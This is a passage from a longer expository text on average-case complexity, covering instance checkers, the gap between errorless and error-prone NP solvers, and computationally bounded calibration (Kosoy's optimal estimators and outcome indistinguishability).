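Bogdanov and Trevisan state the result for uniformly distributed inputs. If every NP problem has an efficient solver that is good on average for yes-or-no answers, then every NP problem also has a randomised solver that finds witnesses. This holds for both errorless and error-prone solvers. The proof requires a failure rate below $1/m^2$ for witnesses of $m$ bits, or one in 10,000 for 100 bits. Ben-David and colleagues allow any distribution for which an efficient algorithm can compute the total probability of all inputs up to a given one. Later work extends the result to all samplable distributions.

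The assumption has to cover all of NP, because adding random conditions to a formula makes it an instance of a different problem. If the assumption holds, a user can obtain and check a witness for almost every input that has one, but the "no" answers remain unchecked.

### Instance checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan found a way to check some answers that have no short witness, by asking the solver further questions and looking for mistakes in its replies. Hirahara's *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) describes their *instance checker* as an efficient randomised procedure that tests whether a possibly buggy program is right about a given input.

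Let $L(x)$ be the right answer on input $x$, and let $C^A(x)$ be the output of the checker $C$ when it puts its questions to a solver $A$. The definition has two conditions, which must hold for every $x$:

- **Completeness:** if the solver is always right, then $\Pr[C^L(x) \ne L(x)] \le 1/4$.
- **Soundness:** for every solver $A$, $\Pr[C^A(x) \notin \{L(x), \bot\}] \le 1/4$.

The probabilities come only from the checker's own coin flips. If the checker is run 101 times and an answer is accepted only when more than half of the runs agree on it, both error rates fall below one in a million. Unlike an errorless heuristic, a checker doesn't have to solve anything, and its soundness doesn't depend on where the question came from.

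Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism is a good example. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A relabelling is an easily checked proof of a "yes" answer, but a "no" answer has no obvious proof that is similarly easy to check. Suppose a solver claims to decide whether any two graphs are isomorphic, and the user wants to know about graphs $G$ and $H$, each with 100 points.

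If the solver outputs "yes", the checker uses it to find the relabelling. The checker marks one point of $G$ by attaching a tail of extra points, marks one point of $H$ in the same way, and runs the solver on the marked graphs to see whether they are still isomorphic. It tries different points of $H$ until the solver outputs "yes", keeps that pair, and repeats the process for the next point of $G$ with a tail of a different length. This takes at most 5,050 runs of the solver. The checker then tests the relabelling directly and outputs "yes" if it works or ⊥ if it doesn't.

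If the solver outputs "no", the checker secretly flips a coin to choose $G$ or $H$, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random, and asks the solver whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to $G$. A solver that is always right outputs "yes" when the coin chose $G$ and "no" when it chose $H$. But if $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the solver's reply matches the coin only half the time. The checker repeats this 20 times, outputs "no" if every reply matches, and otherwise outputs ⊥. The probability that the checker outputs a false "no" is therefore $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

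The checker gets strong evidence that the answer is "no" without finding a witness for it. An AI model that grades proofs does not meet the definition of a checker, because nothing in its design limits how often it accepts a wrong proof.

Instance checkers also exist for much harder problems. Hirahara's examples are the complete (hardest) problems of three classes: PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory; EXP, those solvable in exponential time; and P^#P, those that become easy for someone who can count the solutions of a formula. Every problem that has a checker lies in NEXP ∩ coNEXP, where "yes" and "no" answers both have witnesses that may be exponentially long.

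Nobody has found an instance checker for the complete problems of NP. As before, a checker can extract a witness for a "yes" answer, so the difficulty is with "no". A solver that can count solutions can convince a checker that there are none, but one that can only decide whether a solution exists may not be powerful enough to do so. Hirahara and Santhanam note that known methods of convincing a checker that a formula has no solution require this ability to count, and that reducing the requirement is a well-known open problem.

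The task is easier for a user who has several solvers and knows that at least one of them is always right. If they all agree, their answer is correct. If they disagree, the user has to find out which one to believe. Hirahara calls a procedure that does this a *selector* and constructs one for the complete problems of the class EXP^NP. Those problems cannot have instance checkers unless EXP^NP equals NEXP.

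### Mostly right solvers and checkers for NP

A checker seems able to turn an error-prone solver into an errorless one, but it can also withhold correct answers. In the graph example, the checker tests one answer by querying the solver on many other graphs, so a solver that is right about $G$ and $H$ but wrong about the shuffled copies would only produce ⊥. A solver may be right on most of the user's questions and still wrong on most of the checker's.

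Hirahara and Santhanam compare the checker with an *errorless-to-error-prone reduction*, which solves one distributional problem without errors by querying a solver that is mostly right on another. They also define a relaxed checker, the *average-case instance checker*, which may output ⊥ on a small fraction δ of inputs even when the solver is perfect. The requirements then differ as follows.

| Procedure | Must usually give the right answer if the solver is | Must almost never give a wrong answer if the solver is |
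|---|---|---|
| Average-case instance checker | right on every question | anything at all |
| Errorless-to-error-prone reduction | right on nearly every question | right on nearly every question |

Their theorem concerns *non-adaptive* procedures, which choose all their questions before seeing any replies. (The graph checker is adaptive, because it fixes one pair of points before asking about the next.) The procedures are also *non-uniform*, meaning that for each input size they may use a fixed string of advice that nobody has to compute. For every NP-complete problem, average-case checkers of this kind exist for all samplable distributions if and only if reductions of this kind do, where the second problem is also in NP. (Samplers may use advice here too.)

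To turn a checker into a reduction, Hirahara and Santhanam choose the second distribution to match the checker's questions. They draw an input from the original distribution, run the checker on it, and pick one of its questions at random. Suppose the checker sends the solver 1,000 questions per input, and the solver is wrong on at most one in 200,000 questions from the new distribution. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so at most 0.5% of inputs lead to any wrong reply. On all other inputs, every reply the checker receives is correct. If the checker itself fails on another 0.5% of inputs, the two kinds of failure together affect at most 1%. Wrong answers remain very unlikely on every input, because the checker is safe with any solver.

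This step works because the questions do not depend on the replies. If they did, sampling a typical question could require correct answers to the earlier ones, and the new distribution might be impossible to sample efficiently.

Turning a reduction into a checker is harder, because the reduction is safe only with a solver that is mostly right, while a checker has to work with any solver. Hirahara and Santhanam therefore test the solver first, with a method due to Mahmoody and Xiao. They use the extraction procedure to make the solver produce witnesses, and the advice string contains the fraction of inputs that have one. If this fraction is 60%, a perfect solver produces about 6,000 valid witnesses in a random sample of 10,000 inputs. A solver that produces only 5,500 is missing solutions on about 5% of inputs, far more than chance would explain, and it can't make up the difference because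 witnesses can't be faked. The checker outputs ⊥ if the solver fails the test and runs the reduction if it passes.

The test only has to count successes, so it can establish a solver's accuracy without confirming any "no" answers. Hirahara and Santhanam use it to show, with no unproved assumptions, that every NP-complete problem has an *error-prone* instance checker. The checker tests the solver as a whole and, if the solver passes, repeats its answer. A user can therefore learn that a solver is right 99% of the time, but how to find out which answers are wrong is still an open problem.

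### Problems in which every answer has a witness

For some classes of problem, Hirahara and Santhanam prove outright that solving with errors and solving without them are equally hard on average. One is UP ∩ coUP, in which every input has exactly one witness, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". One problem in this class is deciding whether a number has an odd number of prime factors. For 7614829, the answer is "no", because it is 271 × 28099 and both factors are prime. The factorisation proves the answer, and a "yes" would be just as easy to check.

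The proof replaces the yes-or-no question with the search for its witness. Every input has a witness, so a missing one always means that the solver failed, and a user can check the solver's output and replace it with ⊥ if it is wrong. A yes-or-no solver can find the witness by answering a question about each bit, as in the method of Ben-David and colleagues. If the witness has 200 bits and the solver is wrong on one question in 20,000, the resulting errorless solver outputs ⊥ on at most 1% of inputs. The questions about single bits are in UP ∩ coUP, so if every problem in the class has an efficient error-prone solver for every samplable distribution, every problem also has an errorless one.

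The other result concerns problems in P and solvers in NC1, a class of very fast parallel computations. These solvers may be too weak to run the polynomial-time algorithms for the problems. The witness is a complete record of the computation, with one row for the machine's state at each step. Each entry depends on only a few neighbouring entries in the row before, so a parallel checker can test all the entries at once, in much less time than the computation took. A computation with 1,000 steps and 1,000 memory cells requires a million small tests, and if they all succeed, the last row contains the right answer.

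A record of this kind exists whether the answer is "yes" or "no", because a deterministic algorithm does the same sort of work in both cases. No equivalent is known for NP. The record of an exhaustive search could serve as the witness for "no", but it would be exponentially long. Hirahara and Santhanam could not find a suitable search problem in which every input has a short solution, so the argument does not extend to NP.

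### A barrier to the usual methods

*Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2022) shows that proving that efficient error-prone solvers for NP can be made errorless would need unusual methods. The paper constructs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step and that every algorithm may use. With this oracle, every NP problem has an efficient error-prone solver for every samplable distribution, but some have no efficient errorless solver. Allowing non-uniform solvers (circuits) whose size grows almost as fast as $2^{n/\log n}$ still gives no errorless solver for these problems.

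Many arguments in complexity theory *relativize*, which means they still work if all the algorithms have access to the same oracle. No relativizing proof can show that error-prone solvers for NP give errorless ones, because the proof would also work with Hirahara and Nanashima's oracle, where the conclusion is false.

The barrier leaves open whether the equivalence holds without an oracle. Some proofs do not relativize, including the proof that PSPACE has interactive proofs, which led to instance checkers for PSPACE. That proof turns formulas into polynomials and uses their algebraic structure, which an arbitrary oracle need not have. A checker for NP might use similar ideas.

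### From errorless solvers to solvers that always answer

An errorless solver still outputs ⊥ on some inputs. A separate question is whether efficient errorless solvers for every samplable distribution would imply efficient algorithms that are right on every input. Impagliazzo used the name *Heuristica* for a world where they would not. In that world, hard problems exist, but nobody can efficiently generate hard examples of them.

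Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study this question for the polynomial hierarchy (PH) in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. PH extends NP to questions that alternate a fixed number of times between "there is" and "for every", such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply. A positive answer for NP would imply one for PH, so PH is the natural place to start. In 2021 Hirahara proved that if all of PH is easy on average, then every problem in PH has an algorithm that is always right and takes about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. For $n$ = 1,000 this is about $2^{100}$ steps, far fewer than the $2^{1000}$ of an exhaustive search but still far too many to be practical.

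Goldberg and colleagues prove that the full question for PH is equivalent to one about compressing strings. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within $t$ steps. Their version lets programs use random bits and look up answers to problems in PH. The task is to distinguish strings that have a short program from strings that have none, even if the program can be slightly longer and run for more time. The standard version of the task allows time up to some polynomial in $t$, such as $t^2$, while the mild version allows only $t$ plus a polynomial in the length of the string.

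If $t$ is a million steps and the string has 1,000 bits, the longer limit might be a trillion steps in the standard version and two million in the mild one. The mild version is harder because the two kinds of string are more alike. Goldberg and colleagues show that the standard version is easy exactly when PH is easy on average for errorless solvers, and that the mild version is easy exactly when PH is easy on every input. So ruling out Heuristica for PH amounts to showing that an efficient algorithm for the standard version would give one for the mild version.

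This step cannot relativize either. Goldberg and colleagues rely on oracles from earlier work by Impagliazzo and by Hirahara and Nanashima. Relative to Hirahara and Nanashima's oracle, every problem in PH is easy on average, but UP ∩ coUP is hard on some inputs. With that oracle, a solver can recognise its failures on problems in UP ∩ coUP, because every answer has a witness, but it cannot avoid them all.

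Other barriers affect NP more directly. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that non-adaptive reductions cannot base average-case hardness in NP on the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem, unless PH collapses to a fixed number of alternations, which most complexity theorists doubt. Their result concerns solvers that may give wrong answers. Watson gave the first barrier for errorless solvers in *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP*, using an oracle that rules out relativizing reductions. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) points out that a non-relativizing reduction could still exist. Hirahara and Santhanam have a more modest goal than removing all failures, and they leave open what Bogdanov and Trevisan's result implies for it.

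### If someone settled the question for NP

A proof of the equivalence would mean that efficient error-prone solvers for all of NP could be converted into errorless ones, but not that every individual error-prone solver could be. For random 3SAT with ten clauses per variable, a solver that always answers "unsatisfiable" is almost always right, yet the equivalence would be compatible with Feige's hypothesis that no efficient solver can prove such formulas unsatisfiable. A reduction would query a solver for a different problem and distribution, on which always giving the same answer might fail badly.

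The gap between the two kinds of solver also matters for cryptography, nearly all of which requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. According to Hirahara and Santhanam, this gap is the only obstacle to proving that if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute in the worst case, then one-way functions exist. Hirahara's earlier work shows that if an approximate form of the problem is hard in the worst case, then the problem is hard on average for errorless solvers. Other researchers have shown that one-way functions exist exactly when the problem is hard on average for error-prone solvers.

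This argument needs an equivalence for a single problem, so one for NP as a whole would not be enough. It is also unknown whether average-case hardness of some problem in NP implies that one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, reduce that question to a small gap between two approximation factors for a learning problem, which remains open.

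Refuting the equivalence would be much harder than ruling out a method of proof, because it would require showing that all of NP is easy on average when solvers may make errors and that some of it is hard on average when they may not. This would imply that P and NP differ, since if they were equal, every NP problem would have an efficient solver that is always right. It would also break most cryptography because, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain, error-prone solvers for all of NP could invert any candidate one-way function on most of its outputs. Users could then make the error rate of a "no" as low as they liked with a polynomial increase in running time, but for some problems no efficient method could mark the errors and still answer nearly every question.

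A more likely negative result is that no non-adaptive average-case checker for NP exists. By Hirahara and Santhanam's theorem, this would also rule out the corresponding reductions. Adaptive methods, or methods that examine the solver's code, might still work.

### What the theorem assumes about the user

The advice string would be a serious problem in practice because it contains the exact fraction of inputs that have a solution, and a user who can't check "no" answers has no obvious way to find this out. An error in it can make the test useless. If the advice gives 60% but 70% of inputs have solutions, a solver that misses one solution in seven passes the test, although it is wrong on 10% of all inputs. If only 50% have solutions, even a perfect solver fails.

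The theorem also doesn't account for the size of polynomial factors. A checker that makes $n^3$ queries counts as efficient, but for inputs of 1,000 bits that is a billion queries for each answer. For the union bound to keep the share of inputs with any wrong reply below 0.5%, the solver could be wrong on at most one query in 200 billion. An error-prone scheme can reach any such rate in theory, because its definition allows more running time for a smaller δ, but a real solver with a fixed accuracy of 99% cannot.

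The definition of a checker treats the solver as a fixed function, whose reply to a question never depends on earlier questions. Some checkers rely on this to catch inconsistent replies, but a program that remembers the conversation could adjust its replies to stay consistent. Solvers that use random numbers cause less trouble, because the checker can fix the numbers in advance and reuse them for every question, as Hirahara and Santhanam do in their proofs.

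## What calibration means under a time limit

A solver that cannot recognise its own errors can still attach a probability to each answer. For the licence plates, the right probability seemed to depend on how many primes the friends had time to try. Two theories make that dependence exact. Kosoy's theory compares a forecaster's squared error with that of every other efficient forecaster. *Outcome indistinguishability*, which grew out of research on fairness in prediction, requires that no efficient test can distinguish real outcomes from ones simulated using the forecaster's probabilities. The two requirements are almost the same.

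### The best forecast an efficient algorithm can make

Probability theory describes the best forecast for someone who lacks information. Suppose a dealer draws a playing card and reveals only its colour. The probability of a heart is then 1/2 for a red card and 0 for a black one, and no other forecast that depends only on the colour has a lower expected squared error. Kosoy describes the best forecast in the same way, but limits time instead of information. The forecast may depend on the whole question, but a polynomial-time algorithm has to produce it.

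For a distributional problem $(L, \mathcal{D})$, let $L(x)$ be 1 if the right answer for $x$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An efficient algorithm $P$ is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every efficient algorithm $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\big[(P(x)-L(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\big[(Q(x)-L(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(n),$$

where the error term $\varepsilon(n)$ vanishes as $n$ grows. (In the strictest version it is *negligible*, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/n^d$ for every $d$.) Some error term is necessary, because a rival can always store the answers to a few particular questions. The two expectations are average Brier scores, so the definition rewards both calibration and resolution.

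Being an optimal estimator is a weaker requirement than being an error-prone heuristic, because an optimal estimator may have a large squared error as long as no efficient algorithm has a noticeably smaller one. Kosoy shows that every problem with an efficient algorithm whose error rate is negligible also has an optimal estimator. If one-way functions exist, some problems have an optimal estimator but no such algorithm.

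### A fixed bit that looks random

The standard example of such a problem uses a one-way function $f$ that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone picks two random $n$-bit strings, $x$ and $y$, and publishes $f(x)$ and $y$. The question is whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $y$ has a 1. The answer is fixed, because $f(x)$ determines $x$.

For a small case, let $f(x)$ be $2^x$ modulo 11, as in the discrete logarithm example. If $x$ is 6, or 0110 in binary, then $f(x)$ is 9. If $y$ is 1011, the relevant bits of $x$ are the first, third and fourth, which are 0, 1 and 0. Their sum is odd, so the answer is "yes". Anyone who receives 9 and 1011 can find the answer by trying all ten exponents, but the same search is infeasible for the moduli that cryptographers use.

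Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if $f$ is one-way, no efficient algorithm can guess this bit with more than a negligible advantage over a coin flip. Cryptographers call such a bit a *hard-core bit*. Kosoy uses their result to show that the constant forecast of 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4 on every question, is an optimal estimator. If an efficient algorithm $Q$ had an average squared error of 0.24, a program could guess "yes" with probability $Q(x)$ and be wrong with an average probability of at most $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. It would be right at least 51% of the time, which Goldreich and Levin's theorem rules out. With unlimited time, a forecaster could reverse $f$, report 0 or 1, and have a squared error of 0.

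Low resolution is a fault only if some feasible computation would raise it. The constant forecast for a hard-core bit has no resolution, and neither does a forecast of "24%" for every licence plate. A few divisions would have improved the licence plate forecasts, but no polynomial amount of computation improves the forecast for a hard-core bit.

Gopalan and Hu split squared error in a way that explains why, as the first section noted, it cannot distinguish a random world from a hard calculation. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of "yes" given everything in the question. Then

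$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L(x)-p(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p^*(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(L(x)-p^*(x))^2\big].$$

For a real coin flip, $p^*$ is 1/2, so a forecast of 1/2 is exactly right. Its error of 1/4 comes entirely from the second term, which measures randomness in the world. For a hard-core bit, $p^*$ is 0 or 1, so the same forecast's error comes entirely from the first term, the forecaster's distance from the truth. Forecasters observe only the total, which is 1/4 in both cases.

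### Errors with no usable pattern

If $P$ is the best efficient forecast, its errors should contain no pattern that an efficient algorithm could exploit. Kosoy's second definition makes this precise. For every efficient function $S$ with bounded values,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x)-L(x))\,S(x,P(x))\big] \approx 0.$$

One way to read the condition is as a ban on profitable bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the answer is "yes" and costs $P(x)$, and a gambler buys $S(x, P(x))$ tickets, or sells them if the number is negative. The expected profit is the expression above with its sign reversed. So the condition means that no efficient gambler can expect to make more than a vanishing profit against the forecaster. (Logical induction, which the next section covers, also relies on bets.)

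The forecaster who gives every plate a 24% chance of being prime fails this condition. About 143 of the 1,000 plates have numbers divisible by 7, and none of those is prime. A gambler who sells one ticket on each of those 143 plates at 0.24 makes about 34 in total, or 0.034 per plate averaged over all 1,000.

Such a pattern always gives the forecaster a way to improve. Let $S$ have values between −1 and 1, and suppose that the expectation above is $c$ instead of 0. Replacing $P$ with $P - cS$ changes the squared error by

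$$-2c\,\mathbb{E}[(P-L)S] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] \le -2c^2 + c^2 = -c^2.$$

If no efficient algorithm can beat $P$ by more than ε, then $c^2$ is at most ε, so $c$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in size. An estimator within 0.0001 of the best possible squared error therefore leaves no pattern stronger than 0.01. (The improved algorithm has to know roughly how large a correction to make, which takes a very short advice string.)

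The reverse implication comes from comparing $P$ with any efficient rival $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-L)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P-L)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)(P-L)].$$

The difference $Q - P$ is an efficient function, so the last term is close to zero if the errors of $P$ have no usable pattern. The middle term is never negative, so $Q$ cannot do noticeably better than $P$. The two definitions therefore agree, except that going from the squared-error definition to the pattern definition replaces ε with its square root.

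Calibration follows from the same kind of argument. Suppose that a fraction α of the questions get forecasts between $a$ and $b$, and that in this group the average forecast differs from the fraction of true answers by $d$. Shifting every forecast in the group by $d$ would lower the overall squared error by $\alpha d^2$, which can be at most ε. So the fraction of true answers lies between

$$a - \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad b + \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}.$$

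Kosoy's proof assumes that an efficient algorithm can compute $a$ and $b$, and it allows enough advice to store numbers to a precision of about ε. The guarantee also weakens as the group gets smaller. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 for a group that contains a quarter of the questions, 0.1 for a group that contains 1%, and 1, which is no guarantee, for a group that contains 0.01%. If a system rarely reports 99.9% confidence, a good average score is weak evidence that those reports are calibrated.

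Even a forecast of exactly 1 does not guarantee that the answer is "yes". Under squared error, the penalty for a false certainty is at most 1, so an estimator can be certain and wrong on a vanishing fraction of questions and still be optimal. Kosoy notes that a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a false certainty, might prevent this but causes other difficulties.

These forecasts also obey versions of the usual laws of probability. If two answers cannot both be "yes", the sum of their optimal forecasts is an optimal forecast that one of them is. Dividing the forecast that an answer is "yes" and a condition holds by the forecast that the condition holds gives a conditional probability, provided the condition is not too rare. If two questions are independent in a suitable sense, the product of their forecasts is the forecast that both answers are "yes", so the forecast that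 the hard-core bits of two unrelated puzzles are both 1 is 1/4.

Plain calibration permits large disagreements. As Gopalan and Hu point out, one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, because they group days differently. Optimal estimators cannot disagree like this very often. If $P$ and $Q$ both leave no usable pattern, then $P - Q$ is nearly uncorrelated with the errors of each. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

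$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-Q)^2\big] \approx 0.$$

So the problem and the time limit together determine the probabilities, up to a small average difference. We can therefore speak of *the* probability for a polynomial-time reasoner, at least for typical questions.

Some conditional probabilities have a stable value even when the condition is false. In classical logic a false mathematical assumption implies everything, so it is hard to say what would be likely if it were true. But Kosoy shows that if no efficient algorithm can come close to ruling the condition out, any two optimal estimators for the conditional problem nearly agree on typical questions, including those where the condition fails.

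### Whether optimal estimators exist

Every distributional problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator is given a short advice string. The proof is a simple construction. For each question size and time budget $k$, the advice is the program with the lowest expected squared error within $k$ steps, among all programs up to a certain length, which need not be more than about $\log k$ bits. The estimator runs this program. Finding it may take enormous computation or be impossible for any algorithm. Kosoy suggests thinking of these estimators as fast algorithms that depend on slow preparation.

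An estimator needs no advice if some efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. Such a program exists for hard-core bits, because whoever picks $x$ and $y$ can compute both $f(x)$ and the bit, even though answering someone else's question is hard. For random logical formulas near the point where half have solutions, no such program is obvious.

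The estimator learns from the generated examples. With a budget parameter of $k$, it takes these steps:

1. Let $l$ be $\log_2(k+2)$, rounded down, and generate $l^4$ questions with answers.
2. Run every program of at most $l$ bits on all of these questions, stopping each run after $k$ steps.
3. Choose the program whose outputs have the lowest total squared error.
4. Run that program on the actual question and report its output.

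There are few enough short programs, and enough examples, that a bad program is very unlikely to fit the examples well by chance. Machine learning uses the same principle in *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing, from a limited set of candidates, the one that best fits the known examples.

The procedure is efficient only in the theoretical sense. If $k$ is a million, then $l$ is 19, and the estimator runs about a million programs on 130,321 examples for up to a million steps each. Choosing the best program of 19 bits or fewer can therefore take up to about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ steps, and programs that short can do very little.

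Without advice or a source of answered questions, an optimal estimator may not exist. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer, but no efficient algorithm can work out what it is. If one estimator always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1, then at each size one of them is perfect. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both at every large size, so its error has to approach zero. But then it would find the answers efficiently, which contradicts the assumption.

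### Real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, begin with a test instead of a score. A forecaster's probabilities can be used to simulate outcomes: for each question $x$, flip a coin that comes up 1 with probability $P(x)$, and call the result $\tilde o$. A *distinguisher* $A$ is a program that receives a question and an outcome and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the difference that real outcomes make to how often it outputs 1:

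$$\Big|\Pr[A(x, L(x)) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde o) = 1]\Big|.$$

The forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a chosen set of distinguishers if none of them has an advantage above ε. The definition applies whether the real outcomes are random or determined. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell the two halves apart. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone is then the best that computation allows, as with a hard-core bit.

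The licence plates show how much the largest possible advantage against a forecaster depends on the set of distinguishers. One test checks each number for factors from 7 to 29. It outputs 1 if the number has such a factor and the outcome is "not prime", or if the number has none and the outcome is "prime". With real outcomes, it outputs 1 for 640 of the 1,000 plates (the 400 with a small factor and the 240 primes). When each outcome is simulated with a 24% chance of "prime", it outputs 1 for about 448 (76% of the 400 and 24% of the other 600). Its advantage against the base-rate forecaster is therefore 0.192. The table gives the largest possible advantage of three kinds of test against each forecaster from the first section.

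| Forecaster | Test uses only the forecast and outcome | Test also divides by 7 to 29 | Test also factors the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% for all | 0 | 0.192 | 0.365 |
| 0% or 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |
| 0% or 70% (overconfident) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.324 |
| Factors every number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero in the first column of results means perfect calibration. The overconfident forecaster's 0.18 is its *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Gopalan and Hu prove the general result that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when pairs of forecasts and real outcomes have the same distribution as pairs of forecasts and simulated outcomes. Plain calibration is therefore a form of outcome indistinguishability in which the tests use no information about the question.

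Allowing tests to use the question as well leads to *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. It requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, their miscalibration barely affects the overall figures, but a doctor still should not rely on the predictions for them. Similarly, the base-rate forecaster in the plates example is calibrated overall but not for numbers divisible by 7.

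Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for tests that receive the question, the outcome and the forecast. The equivalence holds if the groups and tests correspond suitably and the tolerances are adjusted. Efficient tests correspond to groups whose members an efficient program can recognise.

This is also where the theory meets Kosoy's. Write $A(x,1)$ and $A(x,0)$ for the test's output when the outcome is 1 or 0, with the forecast as an extra input. Expanding the two probabilities in the definition of the advantage gives

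$$\text{advantage} = \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(L(x)-P(x))\,(A(x,1)-A(x,0))\big]\Big|.$$

This has the same form as Kosoy's condition on patterns, with $A(x,1)-A(x,0)$ as the function $S$. If the tests include every efficient algorithm, the two conditions are essentially the same.

The theories differ in how much computation they allow the forecaster and the rivals or tests it faces. For Kosoy, the forecaster and its rivals may both use any polynomial amount of time. Dwork and colleagues fix the tests first and then construct a forecaster that may be larger than any of them. The construction starts with a constant forecast of 1/2 and searches for a test whose advantage exceeds ε. Each time it finds one, it corrects the forecasts along the pattern of errors the test detects, which reduces their average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That average starts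 at no more than 1/4, so for ε = 0.05 the process stops after at most 100 corrections.

Each correction adds a copy of one test to the forecaster. If the tests are circuits with $s$ gates, the final forecaster needs on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates, however complicated the source of outcomes is. A forecaster can therefore pass simple tests by correcting every error that a simple test can detect, without understanding how the outcomes are produced.

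The search for a successful test uses questions with known outcomes, which take a lot of work to obtain when answers are hard to check. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) report that the number of questions Dwork and colleagues' method needs is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and to the logarithm of the number of tests. Squaring the number of tests therefore only doubles the number of questions, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16.

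Hu and colleagues also argue for choosing tests according to which errors matter. A self-driving car's vision system might be wrong about 1% of images, which could be acceptable if it misses leaves on the road but not if it misses parked vehicles. A test restricted to large obstructions would expose the dangerous errors even if they had little effect on the average error rate.

### If a hard problem becomes easier

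The claim that 1/2 is the best forecast for a hard-core bit assumes that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. More generally, showing that a forecast is optimal requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better, and complexity theorists have very few proofs of that kind. They rely mostly on the fact that many people have tried and failed to find a faster algorithm.

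Two well-known hypotheses with that kind of support failed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in an $n$-point network, and its textbook algorithm takes about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had not reduced either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

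The failure affected a group of connected problems. Researchers had shown that a fast algorithm for a certain problem about triangles in sparse graphs would speed up both 3SUM and APSP, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many regarded it as among the most reliably hard problems in the field. When Claude found a fast algorithm for a version of it, the same connections meant that all the other problems could be solved faster too.

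For a million numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the improvement from $n^2$ to $n^{1.9992}$ reduces the number of steps by only about 1%. Reversing a one-way function must take more than any polynomial number of steps, so a reduction of this size would not break one. The result does weaken the inference from "nobody has found a faster algorithm" to "none exists", especially for claims about exact exponents.

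If someone found an efficient way to reverse $f$, the forecast of 1/2 would no longer be optimal, but it would still be calibrated, because about half the bits are 1. Anyone with enough answered questions can test calibration, but experiments can't establish that no better efficient forecaster exists.

The estimator that searches through short programs doesn't need the assumption. If a fast method of reversing $f$ exists, its program is among them, and the search will find it once the budget is large enough. The estimator is optimal whichever problems turn out to be hard, but no one has proved which probabilities it will report.

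### One fixed budget

An AI system answers a particular question with a particular amount of computation, but optimality in Kosoy's sense describes what happens as questions grow without limit. The defining inequality places no constraint on any single question size, because the error term can take any value at finitely many sizes.

The existence theorems are also limited because they bound the error term only on a kind of average over time budgets, which gives equal weight to each squaring of the budget. More time can only lower the best achievable squared error. The total reduction cannot exceed 1/4, the error of always saying 1/2, so at most 25 squarings can lower it by 0.01 or more. At all other budgets, even a rival with the square of the estimator's time gains little. The theorems cover infinitely many budgets, but every practical budget could be among the exceptions, because five squarings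 take 10 steps to $10^{32}$, more than any computer will ever perform.

The same averaging makes the theory treat some infeasible calculations as easy. Kosoy shows that answers to a problem that takes *quasi-polynomial* time, such as $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, must still get probabilities close to 0 or 1. For $n$ = 1,000, that is about $10^{30}$ steps. The licence plate example does not formally fit the theory either, because primes can be tested in polynomial time and the theory therefore requires certainty about them. Kosoy suggests a stricter time limit, such as the class NC of fast parallel computations, but does not develop this version.

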